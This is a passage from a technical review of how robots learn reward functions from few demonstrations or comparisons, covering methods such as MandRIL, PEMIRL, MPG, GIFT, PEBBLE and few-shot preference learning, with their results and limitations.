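Xu and colleagues' MandRIL algorithm applies MAML to maximum-entropy IRL. The reward is a neural network that takes an image as input, so the algorithm uses counts of visits to each state and action instead of hand-chosen feature counts. For each prior task, it counts how often the demonstrations visit each state, solves for the best policy under the current reward, and computes how often that policy would visit the same states. The difference between the two sets of visits gives the gradient for the inner step. The outer loop applies the same calculation to other demonstrations of the task. On new tasks, the researchers found that taking more inner steps than in training helped,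 with gains continuing up to 20 steps.

MandRIL was first tested on SpriteWorld, a navigation game seen from above. Each task uses three objects drawn from a hundred, one as the goal and two as obstacles, on terrain where the agent should prefer some surfaces to others. The algorithm gets demonstrations in one layout and must produce a reward that still works after the objects have moved. As in the desk problem, a reward that only fits the demonstrated path fails. With fewer than ten demonstrations, MandRIL's rewards led to much better behaviour than the alternatives did, even with objects absent from the prior tasks. A reward network trained from scratch needed about 20 demonstrations to do as well.

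The harder test used simulated houses, with 1,004 prior tasks and five demonstrations of each new task. The agent had to either reach an object or place, or fetch an object and take it somewhere else. The table gives success rates for new tasks. Behavioural cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to copy the demonstrated actions, without inferring a reward.

| Method | Fetching, familiar houses | Navigating, familiar houses | Fetching, new houses | Navigating, new houses |
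|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| Reward learned from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Reward pretrained on all prior tasks together | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

MandRIL gains eight to ten points over training from scratch in fetching, but three points or less in navigation. Training from scratch is a strong baseline because it still uses every first-person view of the house, more than 2,000 images on average, so it can learn useful visual features from one task. The paper reports overall success rates of 77.3% and 82.6% for MandRIL, but these don't match its separate figures for fetching and navigation, which average about 72% and 80% when weighted as in the other rows.

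Pretraining a single reward function on all the prior tasks did worse than starting with random weights. The same prior data helped only when the algorithm optimised for adaptation. This is more direct evidence for meta-learning than the comparison with training from scratch.

The main obstacle to using MandRIL on a robot arm is the inner loop. It solves for the best policy at every step, so it needs a list of possible states and a known rule for how actions change them. Both are available for a grid or a floor plan, but not for an arm pushing a mug. *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar gap between gridworlds and robotics. Its method imitated a gridworld task from one demonstration where single-task IRL needed hundreds, but a preliminary extension with meta-learning had "serious limitations" on simulated robotics benchmarks.

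### Inferring a task code

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presents PEMIRL, a method that avoids both the inner gradient step and the list of states. PEMIRL assumes that a short hidden code $m$ describes how each task differs from the others, such as in the position of the goal. An encoder network infers the code from a demonstration, and a single reward network $f(s,a,m)$ takes the code as an extra input so that it can serve all the tasks.

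To avoid summing over all trajectories, PEMIRL builds on adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains a policy alongside the reward and uses the policy's attempts to estimate what the current reward would produce. The reward sits inside a classifier of the same form as the one in VICE, but the classifier separates demonstrations, rather than success examples, from the policy's behaviour. Training repeats five steps:

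1. The encoder infers a code from a demonstration of some prior task.
2. The policy makes attempts at the task with that code as an input.
3. The algorithm adjusts the encoder and the reward so that the encoder can recover the code from those attempts.
4. It trains the classifier, and so the reward, to tell the demonstrations from the attempts.
5. It trains the policy to make its attempts harder to tell from demonstrations.

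Without step 3, the reward network could ignore the code and learn a single average reward for all tasks. When the researchers removed the step in a maze experiment, the average return fell from −14 to −39.

The demonstrations need no task labels, whereas MandRIL needs them grouped by task. For a new task, the method infers a code from one demonstration and computes a reward from that code, without changing any weights.

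The experiments used four simulated problems: a point moving through a maze, a four-legged "ant", an arm sweeping an object to a target and a Sawyer arm pushing a mug. In all but the ant problem, the researchers trained on 100 tasks and tested on 30 others. The demonstrations came from policies trained with access to the true reward. When the environment stayed the same, learning a reward had little advantage over copying actions. PEMIRL's policy scored −27.2 on pushing the mug, and a policy that used the same kind of code but copied actions scored −28.1. On the maze, copying did slightly better.

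### When the environment changes

The advantage appeared when Yu and colleagues changed the environment after the demonstration. In the maze, they moved a barrier from the left side to the right, so the demonstrated route no longer reached the goal. They also shortened and disabled two of the ant's legs, which forced it to walk differently. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

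| What controls the agent | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that copies actions | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| PEMIRL's original policy | −28.9 | −46.8 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

The second and fourth rows come from the same algorithm and the same demonstration. In the maze, the old policy kept heading right, where the gap used to be. The reward depended mainly on the goal's location, so a new policy trained on it could find another way round. A copied policy provides only actions that suited the old environment, with no measure of whether they still work, so it can't guide retraining.

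This makes the comparison somewhat uneven, since the new policies had extra practice in the changed environment and the copied ones did not. But the policy trained on AIRL's reward also had extra practice and still failed, so the reward itself must have made the difference. The ant result is weaker evidence of generalisation to new tasks, because the ant had only two tasks, walking forward and backward, and reached less than half of the expert's return.

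A learned reward can also depend on the old environment. Suppose that moving right early in the maze was always a sign of a good demonstration. A reward that credits the movement itself would explain the demonstrations well and mislead the robot once the barrier moves. PEMIRL therefore splits its reward into two parts:

$$f(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, m) = r(s_t, m) + \gamma\, h(s_{t+1}, m) - h(s_t, m)$$

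The part $r$ depends only on the state and the task code, so it can't reward an action directly. The terms with $h$, known as potential-based shaping, can reward progress along the way. Over a whole attempt with $\gamma = 1$, they nearly all cancel, leaving only $h$ at the end minus $h$ at the start, so a robot that moves right and then back gains nothing from them for the detour. This shaping can speed up practice without changing which policy is best, whatever the dynamics. But $r$ may still not capture the teacher's goal. Villin and colleagues point out that demonstrations from one fixed environment generally leave part of the reward undetermined, so the learned reward may not transfer to an environment where that part matters.

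Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, use shaping to learn a reusable reward from five demonstrations on a real arm. Their method, FLORA, has a language model write a short program that measures progress from the tracked positions of the gripper and objects. A numerical search then sets the program's thresholds and weights. The reward guided a Franka arm as it learned to insert a peg, open a box and unscrew a bulb, and it carried over without retraining to new positions, camera views and objects. FLORA relies on pretrained vision and language models rather than a prior learned from other robot tasks. Shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only relative to a true signal of success, which someone still has to provide.

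Learning a reward from one demonstration saves the teacher time, but the robot still needs a lot of practice to learn a policy from that reward. Training new policies with PEMIRL's learned rewards took 5.4 million simulated steps on the maze and 18 million on the ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million with the true reward. At ten commands a second, 5.4 million steps would take a real robot 150 hours.

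### Related demonstrations without their environments

PEMIRL also practises in the environments of the prior tasks, which took about 32 million steps for the maze. This may be impossible for a real robot. For example, a company might have recordings of robots cleaning many kitchens but no way to put a robot back into each one. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) presents MPG, a method that practises only in the target environment. It learns from that practice, a few demonstrations of the target task, and many recorded demonstrations of related tasks.

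MPG addresses variation within a task. The objects, the table and the arm may all start in new positions, so a handful of demonstrations covers only a few of the situations the robot will meet. MPG's reward has one part that identifies good behaviour and another that guides the robot back when it strays.

The algorithm recognises good behaviour with a classifier $d(\tau, s, a)$, called the multi-task discriminator. Given a demonstration $\tau$, a state $s$ and an action $a$, it estimates whether an expert at the demonstrated task would take that action in that state. Most of its training data comes from the related demonstrations. A demonstration paired with a step from another demonstration of the same task is a positive example, and one paired with a step from a different task is a negative example. The algorithm also adds the robot's own recent steps as negatives, much as VICE does. To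 succeed across many tasks, the classifier has to compare the step with the demonstration instead of memorising one task's movements.

Far from any demonstrated state, this classifier may return nearly the same low score everywhere. The other part of the reward, $p(s)$, estimates how many steps the robot is from the nearest expert state. Liu and Zhang call it proximity, though it is really a distance, with 0 at the expert states and higher values further away. Training pushes $p$ as high as possible on the states the robot visits, under two constraints:

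$$p(s_t) \le p(s_{t+1}) + \zeta, \qquad p(s_{\text{expert}}) = 0$$

Each step adds $\zeta$, set to 0.001, to the limit on $p$. Suppose the gripper drops a block, and the robot's experience contains a 60-step path back to a demonstrated state. Chaining the constraint along that path limits $p$ to 0.06. If the robot later finds a 40-step path, the limit drops to 0.04. Because training pushes $p$ up to the limit, $p$ comes to measure the length of the shortest path back that the robot has found.

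The full reward adds the classifier's score to the progress made in one step:

$$\tilde{R}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = d(s_t, a_t) + \lambda\,\big[p(s_t) - p(s_{t+1})\big]$$

All the experiments set $\lambda = 100$, so moving one step closer to the expert states earns 0.1. The progress term is another case of potential-based shaping, apart from discounting and the changes in $p$ during training. The robot cycles through collecting experience, updating $d$ and $p$, and improving its policy. If $d$ gives a step a score above 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the task, for looking expert, the algorithm adds that state to the expert states from which $p$ measures distance. This extends a small set of demonstrations, but if the classifier wrongly gave a state a high score, the robot would then try to return to it.

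### What MPG achieved

Liu and Zhang tested MPG on nine simulated tasks. The maze task had two target demonstrations, block stacking had 25, and the seven manipulation tasks from the FactorWorld benchmark had between 2 and 25. The maze and stacking tasks each had three related tasks, and FactorWorld had ten, with 200 demonstrations of each related task. Planners and scripted programs produced all the demonstrations. The policies received positions and other measurements instead of camera images.

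They compared MPG with nine baselines. Three copy the demonstrated actions. BC learns from the target demonstrations alone, while DemoConditioned-BC and Transformer-BC are also pretrained on the related demonstrations. GAIL, PEMIRL and a multi-task version of AIRL learn by distinguishing demonstrations from the robot's behaviour. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for demonstrated steps and 0 for all others. Goal Proximity rewards progress towards the goal, measured along the demonstrations. DVD uses a multi-task classifier like MPG's but trains it only once, before the robot starts to practise.

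| Task | MPG | Strongest baseline on that task |
|---|---|---|
| Navigating a maze | 94.1% | 96.0% (Goal Proximity) |
| Stacking blocks | 61.6% | 25.9% (GAIL) |
| Opening a drawer | 94.1% | 66.4% (Transformer-BC) |
| Locking a door | 57.6% | 52.0% (DemoConditioned-BC) |
| Unlocking a door | 78.6% | 61.4% (DemoConditioned-BC) |
| Sliding a plate back | 63.9% | 35.5% (GAIL) |
| Opening a door | 97.0% | 50.2% (GAIL) |
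| Pulling a lever | 93.2% | 52.2% (GAIL) |
| Pressing a button past a wall | 90.5% | 69.0% (DemoConditioned-BC) |
| **Average** | **81.2%** | **56.5%** |

MPG's 24.7-point lead is over the best baseline on each task, which is a demanding comparison. The best single baseline, DemoConditioned-BC, averaged 40.7%. The results for individual tasks are less certain than the average. Each comes from five training runs, and of the eight tasks where MPG led, only opening a drawer and opening a door have 95% confidence intervals for MPG and the strongest baseline that don't overlap. On locking a door, MPG's interval runs from about 26% to 89%.

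DVD averaged only 14.6%, which Liu and Zhang attribute to policies exploiting its fixed reward, as happened with fixed goal classifiers. PEMIRL's 11.0% doesn't show that its approach is unsound, because meta-training used much of a fixed training budget and PEMIRL was the only method whose policy didn't start from a clone of the demonstrations.

Without the related demonstrations, MPG's performance fell to roughly that of the proximity part alone, so the classifier's contribution comes mostly from demonstrations of other tasks. In block stacking, increasing the number of related tasks from two to four helped, but increasing it from four to eight did not. The benefit shrinks as target demonstrations accumulate. With 200 target demonstrations, MPG averaged 85% on five tasks and representative baselines averaged 70%. At that point, Liu and Zhang no longer see a clear advantage.

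So although MPG needs few demonstrations, it needs a lot of practice. Liu and Zhang describe the online training as "fairly sample hungry" and give no total number of steps, so it is hard to judge whether it would be practical on a physical robot. MPG also lacks one of the main attractions of IRL, a reward that can be reused. Its reward changes along with the policy throughout training, and Liu and Zhang state that it can't train a new policy from scratch. Unlike PEMIRL's reward, it can't simply be reused if the robot changes or the barrier moves.

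### Keeping the reward and translating the scene

A different problem is that a fixed reward doesn't cover new objects. If the teacher showed the robot how to keep coffee away from a laptop, the reward has a weight for the laptop but none for a camera. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) leaves the learned reward unchanged and uses a language model to translate the new scene into terms the reward already covers. The prior knowledge therefore comes from text instead of other robot tasks.

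GIFT first learns a linear reward by maximum-entropy IRL. It then gives GPT-4o the demonstrations and reference trajectories from the same scenes, such as the shortest path a planner would take. Both are given as named measurements over time, such as the mug's distance from the laptop. The language model describes an intent that would explain how the demonstrations differ from the references, such as keeping liquids away from water-sensitive electronics. It then turns that intent into a question about objects, such as whether they are sensitive to water.

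When the robot meets a new scene, the language model matches each new object to a training object with the same role, or marks it as a distractor. A camera becomes a laptop, while its position and the robot's pose stay the same. The reward then scores the translated trajectory:

$$\tilde{R}(\xi' \mid \hat{\omega}) = R_\theta\big(f_{\hat{\omega}}(\xi')\big)$$

Here $\xi'$ is a trajectory in the new scene, $\hat{\omega}$ is the inferred intent and $f_{\hat{\omega}}$ is the translation. GIFT only changes what counts as a laptop and leaves the weights $\theta$ fixed, so it can't repair a reward that penalises the middle of the desk instead of the laptop.

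Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tasks with a simulated Jaco arm: carrying a mug, sweeping papers away from a spill, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer. Packing and storing each had two possible intents, such as packing art supplies or packing reading material. The test scenes contained different objects from the training scenes, all from a pool of more than 50. They measured how often the translated reward ranked the better of two trajectories higher. GIFT beat the next best method by about 20% on packing and storing, and by 7% on the two simpler tasks. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by asking the language model for matches without telling it the intent. After a demonstration with a paintbrush, matching by appearance or description tended to match the paintbrush with a toothbrush but not with modelling clay.

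The physical experiments recreated packing art supplies and storing valuables with a Franka arm, and GIFT inferred the intent from demonstrations recorded on that arm. It then used the translated reward to assign a probability to each trajectory in sets of four, where each trajectory moved a different unfamiliar object. GIFT favoured packing the modelling clay and storing an iPhone, and treated the misleading objects as distractors. This tests whether the reward picks the right object from four prepared movements. The arm didn't have to learn a new movement from the reward, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a policy trained on that reward would exploit its flaws.

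The inferred intent can be wrong even when it fits every demonstration. Someone who packs a paintbrush may want to pack all art supplies, including clay, or only painting supplies. Amin and colleagues found that language models vary unpredictably in how general an intent they infer. The prompt also influences this, since it includes instructions to be as specific as possible but to name categories instead of objects. They measured how closely the wording of each inferred intent matched the true one. The inferred intents scored higher than a generic statement such as "the human prefers to move objects", but an intent that is slightly too broad or too narrow could easily do so too.

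GIFT has no calibrated measure of confidence and doesn't ask the teacher when it is unsure. It either gives an object the full role of a training object or treats it as a distractor, so a small error in the inferred intent can reverse how the robot treats that object. Amin and colleagues prove a limit on how much translation can distort the reward, but the limit measures similarity according to the inferred intent, so it offers no protection if that intent is wrong. The experiments also gave the language model correct names for all the objects. On a real desk, a vision system would have to supply the names, and if it labelled a camera as a paperweight, the robot would treat the camera as safe to carry coffee over.

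## Learning a reward from a few comparisons

A teacher can compare clips of the robot's practice without having to perform the task. The algorithm chooses the clips, so it can select comparisons that would reduce uncertainty in its current reward function. But training a reward network from scratch takes a great many comparisons.

### Starting from nothing

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) presented the algorithm that most later work uses as its baseline. PEBBLE learns one task at a time, without data from other tasks. It fits a reward network to the teacher's comparisons of clips with the Bradley-Terry loss, trains a policy on that reward, then shows the teacher new clips and repeats.

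An untrained policy moves aimlessly, so a teacher can say little when comparing two clips of it. PEBBLE therefore has the robot explore before the teacher compares any clips, using an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. It also stores all of the robot's experience and keeps reusing it. The stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward network changes, so the algorithm recalculates them all. This relabelling improved performance considerably on a simulated four-legged robot.

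Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on six tasks from Meta-World, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and so on. A program answered the comparisons using the true reward. PEBBLE matched a policy trained directly on the true reward, using 2,500 to 10,000 comparisons on four tasks and 25,000 to 50,000 on the other two. Hejna and Sadigh put the number of comparisons for opening a drawer at 25,000. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, a person would take 21 to 35 hours to answer that many.

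When Lee and colleagues answered the questions themselves, they chose simpler goals. They used 50 comparisons to teach a hopping robot a backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a leg. They used another 200 to correct a case of reward exploitation, in which a simulated two-legged walker had earned the maximum score from the benchmark's hand-written reward while using only one leg. With the comparisons, it learned to walk on both.

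### Pretraining on ten other tasks

Hejna and Sadigh's few-shot preference learning keeps most of PEBBLE's loop but replaces the initial exploration with knowledge from prior tasks. They made 25 variations of each of ten Meta-World tasks by changing where the objects start and where they should end up. For each variation they recorded 52 attempts. A scripted expert made 15, experts at other variations of the same task made 25, experts at different tasks made 10, and the last two used random actions. A program then compared random pairs of 25-step segments from these attempts. Because the attempts were so mixed, the comparisons include good behaviour, useless behaviour and near misses, such as a drawer pulled to the wrong position.

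The labels came from the true rewards, which a real robot's old tasks may not have. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that one could instead label a task's own policy as better at that task than policies for other tasks, if the old policies are available.

They then trained the reward network with MAML. In each round, the algorithm takes four tasks, adapts the network to 32 comparisons from each, and tests the adapted network on 32 others. It trains an ensemble of three networks.

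The new task then proceeds in a loop:

1. The robot practises with its current policy, usually for 5,000 steps, and the algorithm stores what happened.
2. The algorithm picks 8 to 20 pairs of clips, and the teacher compares them.
3. The algorithm returns the reward networks to their pretrained weights and adapts them to all the answers collected so far.
4. The policy keeps training on the stored experience, with rewards from the newly adapted networks.

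### Choosing which pair to show

The algorithm draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the three networks disagree most, measured by the standard deviation of their predictions. Suppose the networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the teacher will prefer the first clip. The standard deviation is 0.33, and whatever the teacher answers, at least one network will have been badly wrong. If the networks instead give 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88, the standard deviation is 0.02. The teacher will probably confirm what all three already predict, so asking would add little information.

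PEBBLE's default rule is slightly different. It picks pairs with a predicted probability close to 0.5, which could include a pair that the networks score at 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. All three networks rate these clips as about equally good, and the teacher's answer may be little better than random.

Choosing by disagreement helped a lot with opening a drawer but made no difference on some other tasks. Lee and colleagues similarly found little difference between their selection rules on simple tasks and a clearer advantage for uncertainty-based rules on harder ones.

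### Going back to the pretrained weights

Step 3 resets the network to its meta-trained weights, discarding the previous round of adaptation, because meta-training prepares the network to adapt from those particular weights. After the first feedback session, the weights have moved, and a few more steps from the new position may not work as well.

The comparisons also change as the robot improves. Early on, a robot learning to open a drawer mostly moves its hand around, so the teacher favours whichever clip brings the hand closer to the handle. A network that keeps building on its updates from these early comparisons may strongly reward a hand near the handle by the time the robot first pulls the drawer open. After a reset, the network fits the early and late answers together. It takes up to 40 adaptation steps, stopping once it predicts 95% of the answers correctly, and switches to ordinary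 training if 40 steps aren't enough.

To test this, Hejna and Sadigh ran a baseline called Init, which starts from the same pretrained weights but never returns to them. Init generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method, so pretraining helps on its own and re-adapting helps further. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reset, because Init also uses an ordinary training algorithm instead of MAML's adaptation steps. On a simpler task, making a simulated cheetah run at a set speed, Init did almost as well as the full method.

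### A twentyfold reduction

The main test used six Meta-World tasks that were not among the ten prior tasks. A program answered the comparisons. The table gives the budgets for few-shot preference learning and for a separate run in which Hejna and Sadigh gave PEBBLE twenty times as much feedback.

| New task | Few-shot preference learning | PEBBLE with 20 times the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a window | 200 | 4,000 |
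| Closing a door | 200 | 4,000 |
| Unlocking a door | 500 | 10,000 |
| Pressing a button | 500 | 10,000 |
| Opening a drawer | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 2,500 | 50,000 |

With the smaller budgets, few-shot preference learning matched a policy trained on the true reward on every task except pressing a button. PEBBLE could not learn a useful policy from the same number of comparisons, and even with twenty times as many, it did no better than the few-shot method. Half the budget was nearly enough for the few-shot method to close the window, unlock the door and sweep.

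This is a large reduction, but 1,000 or 2,500 comparisons is still far more than a few. Hejna and Sadigh say the most complex tasks still need more feedback than they would like. The reduction also depends on the much larger set of comparisons from the prior tasks, which used the same simulated arm.

In the cheetah experiment, comparisons worked better than examples of success. After pretraining on ten other speeds, the method needed only about 100 comparisons to teach the cheetah to run at 1.5 metres per second. PEBBLE didn't get close with 1,000. Hejna and Sadigh also tried recursive classification of examples, a method that learns from examples of successful states. Given 200 states from an expert runner, it learned more slowly than their method did from 200 comparisons, and its final policy was worse. It failed completely when they gave it random states with only the speed changed to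 1.5. Those states had the right speed but not the joint positions of a running cheetah, which a teacher would struggle to specify by hand.

### When people answered

A simulated teacher can compare two clips that differ by a millimetre. When Hejna and Sadigh replaced it with a person, the pairs with the most disagreement often looked identical. They let the person skip questions, though each skip counted towards the budget, and on the Meta-World tasks they chose the first half of the pairs at random. They also trained the policy for longer between sessions. The person's answers were still sometimes inconsistent with the true reward.

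One person who knew preference learning and the benchmarks answered 36 comparisons for moving a point to a hidden goal, 48 for reaching with a two-joint arm, 64 for closing a window and 100 for closing a door. Few-shot preference learning closed the window, while PEBBLE failed completely. On the two Meta-World tasks, the person also skipped fewer questions and answered more accurately with the few-shot method. The pretrained reward sends the arm towards objects early, which makes the clips easier to tell apart. In one of the last window questions, the few-shot method showed a closed window and an open one, while PEBBLE showed two similar arm positions.

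Pretraining hurt performance on the door-closing task. The arm can close the door by slamming into it, which is probably how PEBBLE made real progress. The pretrained reward encouraged the arm to grasp the handle first, and 100 answers were not enough to overcome this. A teacher might well prefer the gentler method, but the benchmark only measures whether the door closes.

Hejna and Sadigh trained only two policies per method on each of these tasks. In another test, the same person and three others who knew robot learning each gave 48 answers per policy on the reaching task. The few-shot method did better with all four teachers. Its performance held up until a teacher's agreement with the true reward fell below about 75%, though four people are too few to locate that threshold precisely.

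### Moving to a real arm

Hejna and Sadigh also tested policies on a Franka arm, which had to move its hand or push a block to a hidden goal. They trained the policies entirely in simulation and then transferred them to the arm. A program labelled the comparisons used in training, 200 for reaching and 2,000 for pushing. The table gives the average final distance from the goal in metres.

| Task | Few-shot preference learning | PEBBLE |
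|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 0.061 | 0.105 |
| Reaching, second goal | 0.056 | 0.129 |
| Pushing, first goal | 0.188 | 0.280 |
| Pushing, second goal | 0.056 | 0.173 |

The few-shot method got closer than PEBBLE every time, but none of its average distances met the researchers' threshold for success, which was 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing. The first pushing result is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.175. Some of the error comes from the transfer to the real arm. The experiment supports the claim that the learned rewards transfer to the real arm better than PEBBLE's, but it doesn't test whether a person could teach the arm directly.

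### Learning from data nobody has labelled

The robot generates far more experience than a teacher can judge. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) uses that experience to train the reward network to predict the effects of actions. The network compresses each state and action into a code. One output turns the code into a reward, and another uses it to predict a code for the next state. The prediction needs no labels, so the network can learn from everything the robot does, and the teacher's answers are needed only to connect the code to a reward.

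They trained the prediction in two ways. The distillation version moves the predicted code closer to the real one, and the contrastive version learns to pick the real next state out of a batch. A program answered all the comparisons. The scores below compare each policy's true reward with that of a policy trained on the true reward, averaged over training, so 1 means equal performance.

| Task | Labels (more / fewer) | PEBBLE, more labels | PEBBLE, fewer labels | Distillation, fewer labels | Contrastive, fewer labels |
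|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 500 / 50 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Four-legged walking | 500 / 50 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Cheetah running | 500 / 50 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Pressing a button | 10,000 / 2,500 | 0.66 | 0.37 | Collapsed | 0.49 |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 / 2,500 | 0.28 | 0.15 | Collapsed | 0.21 |

Metcalf and colleagues claim to match earlier methods with 50 labels instead of 500. These figures support the claim for four-legged walking with the distillation version, and the other two locomotion tasks come fairly close. The gains on manipulation are much smaller. The contrastive version scored 0.21 on the sweeping task with 2,500 labels. Hejna and Sadigh matched the true reward on that task with the same number of labels, although they measured final success instead of an average over training. Prior tasks seem to help more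 than knowledge of the dynamics when the robot has to handle objects.

Data from poor behaviour can also help train the reward network. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) have the robot act at random for 50,000 steps and label every step with the lowest possible reward. A few of these labels will be wrong, but the error is small because random movement rarely achieves much. They pretrain the reward network on these labels, then let the policy practise briefly before the first question so that the teacher doesn't spend time judging more random movement.

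They added this step to four preference-learning algorithms and tested them on nine simulated tasks, with a program making the comparisons. The step significantly improved either final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 combinations, and never made either significantly worse. Data from poor attempts at a related task worked about as well as data from random movement on the target task. For example, a half-trained policy for opening drawers supplied useful data for opening doors.

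Muslimani and Taylor also tested the method with 16 participants. Seven gave 40 comparisons per algorithm to teach a pendulum to swing up, and 12 gave 48 to teach a cart to balance a pole. The method beat PEBBLE on at least one of the two measures in each task. Twelve of the 16 participants had a background in AI, and neither task involves handling objects, but this is still better evidence about real teachers than most of the field offers. Fewer than half of the 45 preference-learning studies that Muslimani and Taylor surveyed had tested their algorithms with anyone besides the authors.

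### Asking questions that someone can answer

Hejna and Sadigh dealt with indistinguishable clips by letting the teacher skip them. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, try to avoid producing them. They point out that clips from a single policy tend to look alike, because each update changes the policy only slightly. Their algorithm trains a new policy from scratch after each round of answers and compares it with earlier ones. A second network learns from the pairs that the teacher could not judge, and estimates whether the teacher will be able to judge a new pair. The algorithm favours pairs with a high estimate. It also adds the estimate to the policy's reward:

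$$r = 0.4\,R^H + 0.6\,R^D$$

Here $R^H$ is the reward learned from the teacher's preferences and $R^D$ rewards behaviour that is easy to tell apart from that of earlier policies. Kadokawa and colleagues report that legged robots learned from fewer comparisons than with previous methods, and they ran the resulting policies on real robots. With their settings, each new policy takes about 4.9 million simulated steps to train and yields only ten comparisons. That may be practical in a fast simulator, but not for a robot arm that has to practise in the real world.

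*SPEAR* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea when the teacher is a vision-language model that compares two camera images and may decline to answer. It scores each pair of images by multiplying the expected information from an answer by the estimated probability of getting one. A pair with expected information of 0.9 and a 10% chance of an answer scores 0.09, while a pair with 0.5 and an 80% chance scores 0.4.

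In a drawer-opening experiment where a program imitated the average behaviour of five vision-language models, choosing the pairs most likely to get an answer raised the final success rate to 69.7%, from 14.0% with random pairs. Choosing the most informative pairs raised it only to 21.0%, and combining the two methods raised it to 80.7%. Similar images cause wrong answers as well as missing ones. When the five models compared frames one to five steps apart in a recording, they declined 75.9% of the questions and got only 61.5% of the rest right. With frames more than 30 steps apart, they declined 28.3% and were almost always right.

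### Replacing the person with a model

With a real vision-language model answering, SPEAR needed 960 questions to reach 30% success on opening a drawer, compared with 1,640 for an earlier method that chose its questions at random. The two methods got almost the same number of usable answers (676 for SPEAR and 729 for the earlier method), so nearly all of the reduction came from asking fewer questions that the model declined to answer. At about 30 seconds per question, SPEAR also cut the total time from 13.6 hours to 9.1.

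SPEAR averaged 88.9% success across six Meta-World tasks, compared with 65.1% for the earlier method. Part of the gain came from a rough reward program that the vision-language model wrote from the task description. The robot practised with this program until it stopped improving, then switched to the reward learned from comparisons. The early practice gave the model more meaningful behaviour to compare.

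Wu and colleagues also trained a real Mobile ALOHA arm from scratch. The vision-language model made 720 comparisons for opening a drawer, 660 for opening a window and 500 for pushing a ball. They report that all three policies converged but give no success rates. People didn't have to make the comparisons, but someone still had to do the harder work of putting the object back after every 50 steps. The drawer task took 18,200 steps, which means about 364 resets over more than five hours.

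In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) combine preference labels that are easy to get with labels that are harder to get. The easy ones come from a small model that scores how well each image matches a description of the task. The clip with the higher total score is labeled as preferred. These labels are often wrong, so the algorithm checks them against the reward network. If $p$ is the probability that the reward network gives to the small model's label, their disagreement is $-\ln p$.

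Suppose the algorithm accepts labels with a disagreement below 2 and flips those above 4. If the reward network gives a label a probability of 0.9, the disagreement is 0.1 and the algorithm keeps the label. At a probability of 0.01, the disagreement is 4.6, so the algorithm assumes the label is wrong and flips it. At 0.05, the disagreement is 3.0, and the pair becomes a candidate for the expensive source, which can be a person or a large vision-language model. The expensive source's answers then improve both the reward network and the cheap model. However, a confidently wrong reward network will flip correct labels without anyone seeing them.

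On Meta-World tasks, Ghosh and colleagues report matching PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer expensive labels. The total saving rose to between 75% and 90% when they adapted a cheap labeling model to one task and then reused it on related tasks. Here too, part of the saving comes from earlier tasks, but the knowledge is stored in the labeling model rather than in the reward network's starting weights.

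## Extracting skills from mixed data with human labels

A robot that learns from comparisons usually has to discover its movements one motor command at a time. In a task with several stages, such as opening a microwave, moving a kettle and turning on a burner, it may practise for a long time before it does anything worth comparing. Skills help because each decision triggers a whole movement. The robot learns these skills from recordings of earlier activity, so poor recordings produce poor skills. Wang and colleagues' method, Skill Preferences (SkiP), uses human labels to select the good recordings and then comparisons to teach the new task.

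### Ten actions in one code

SkiP builds on SPiRL, short for skill-prior reinforcement learning, which Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020) introduced in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*. SPiRL learns from recordings of a robot doing many different things, without rewards or any note of what the robot was trying to achieve. The algorithm cuts the recordings into short windows of equal length, which in SkiP is ten actions. In the simulated kitchen that both methods use, an action consists of nine numbers, seven for the arm's joints and two for the gripper, so ten actions make 90 numbers. SPiRL's encoder compresses a window into a code of ten numbers, and its decoder tries to reproduce the actions from that code. Training maximises

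$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(\mathbf{a} \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid \mathbf{a}) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the window of actions, $z$ is the code, $q$ is the encoder, $p(\mathbf{a} \mid z)$ is the decoder and $p(z)$ is a standard bell curve. The left-hand term rewards accurate reproduction of the actions. The other term uses the KL divergence, $D_{KL}$, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, to keep the codes close to the bell curve. A code drawn at random from the bell curve should then decode to something like a recorded movement.

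A longer skill takes the robot further with each decision, but there are more possible long movements to choose from. Pertsch and colleagues found that very short skills helped too little and very long ones slowed learning.

### Which skills suit a situation

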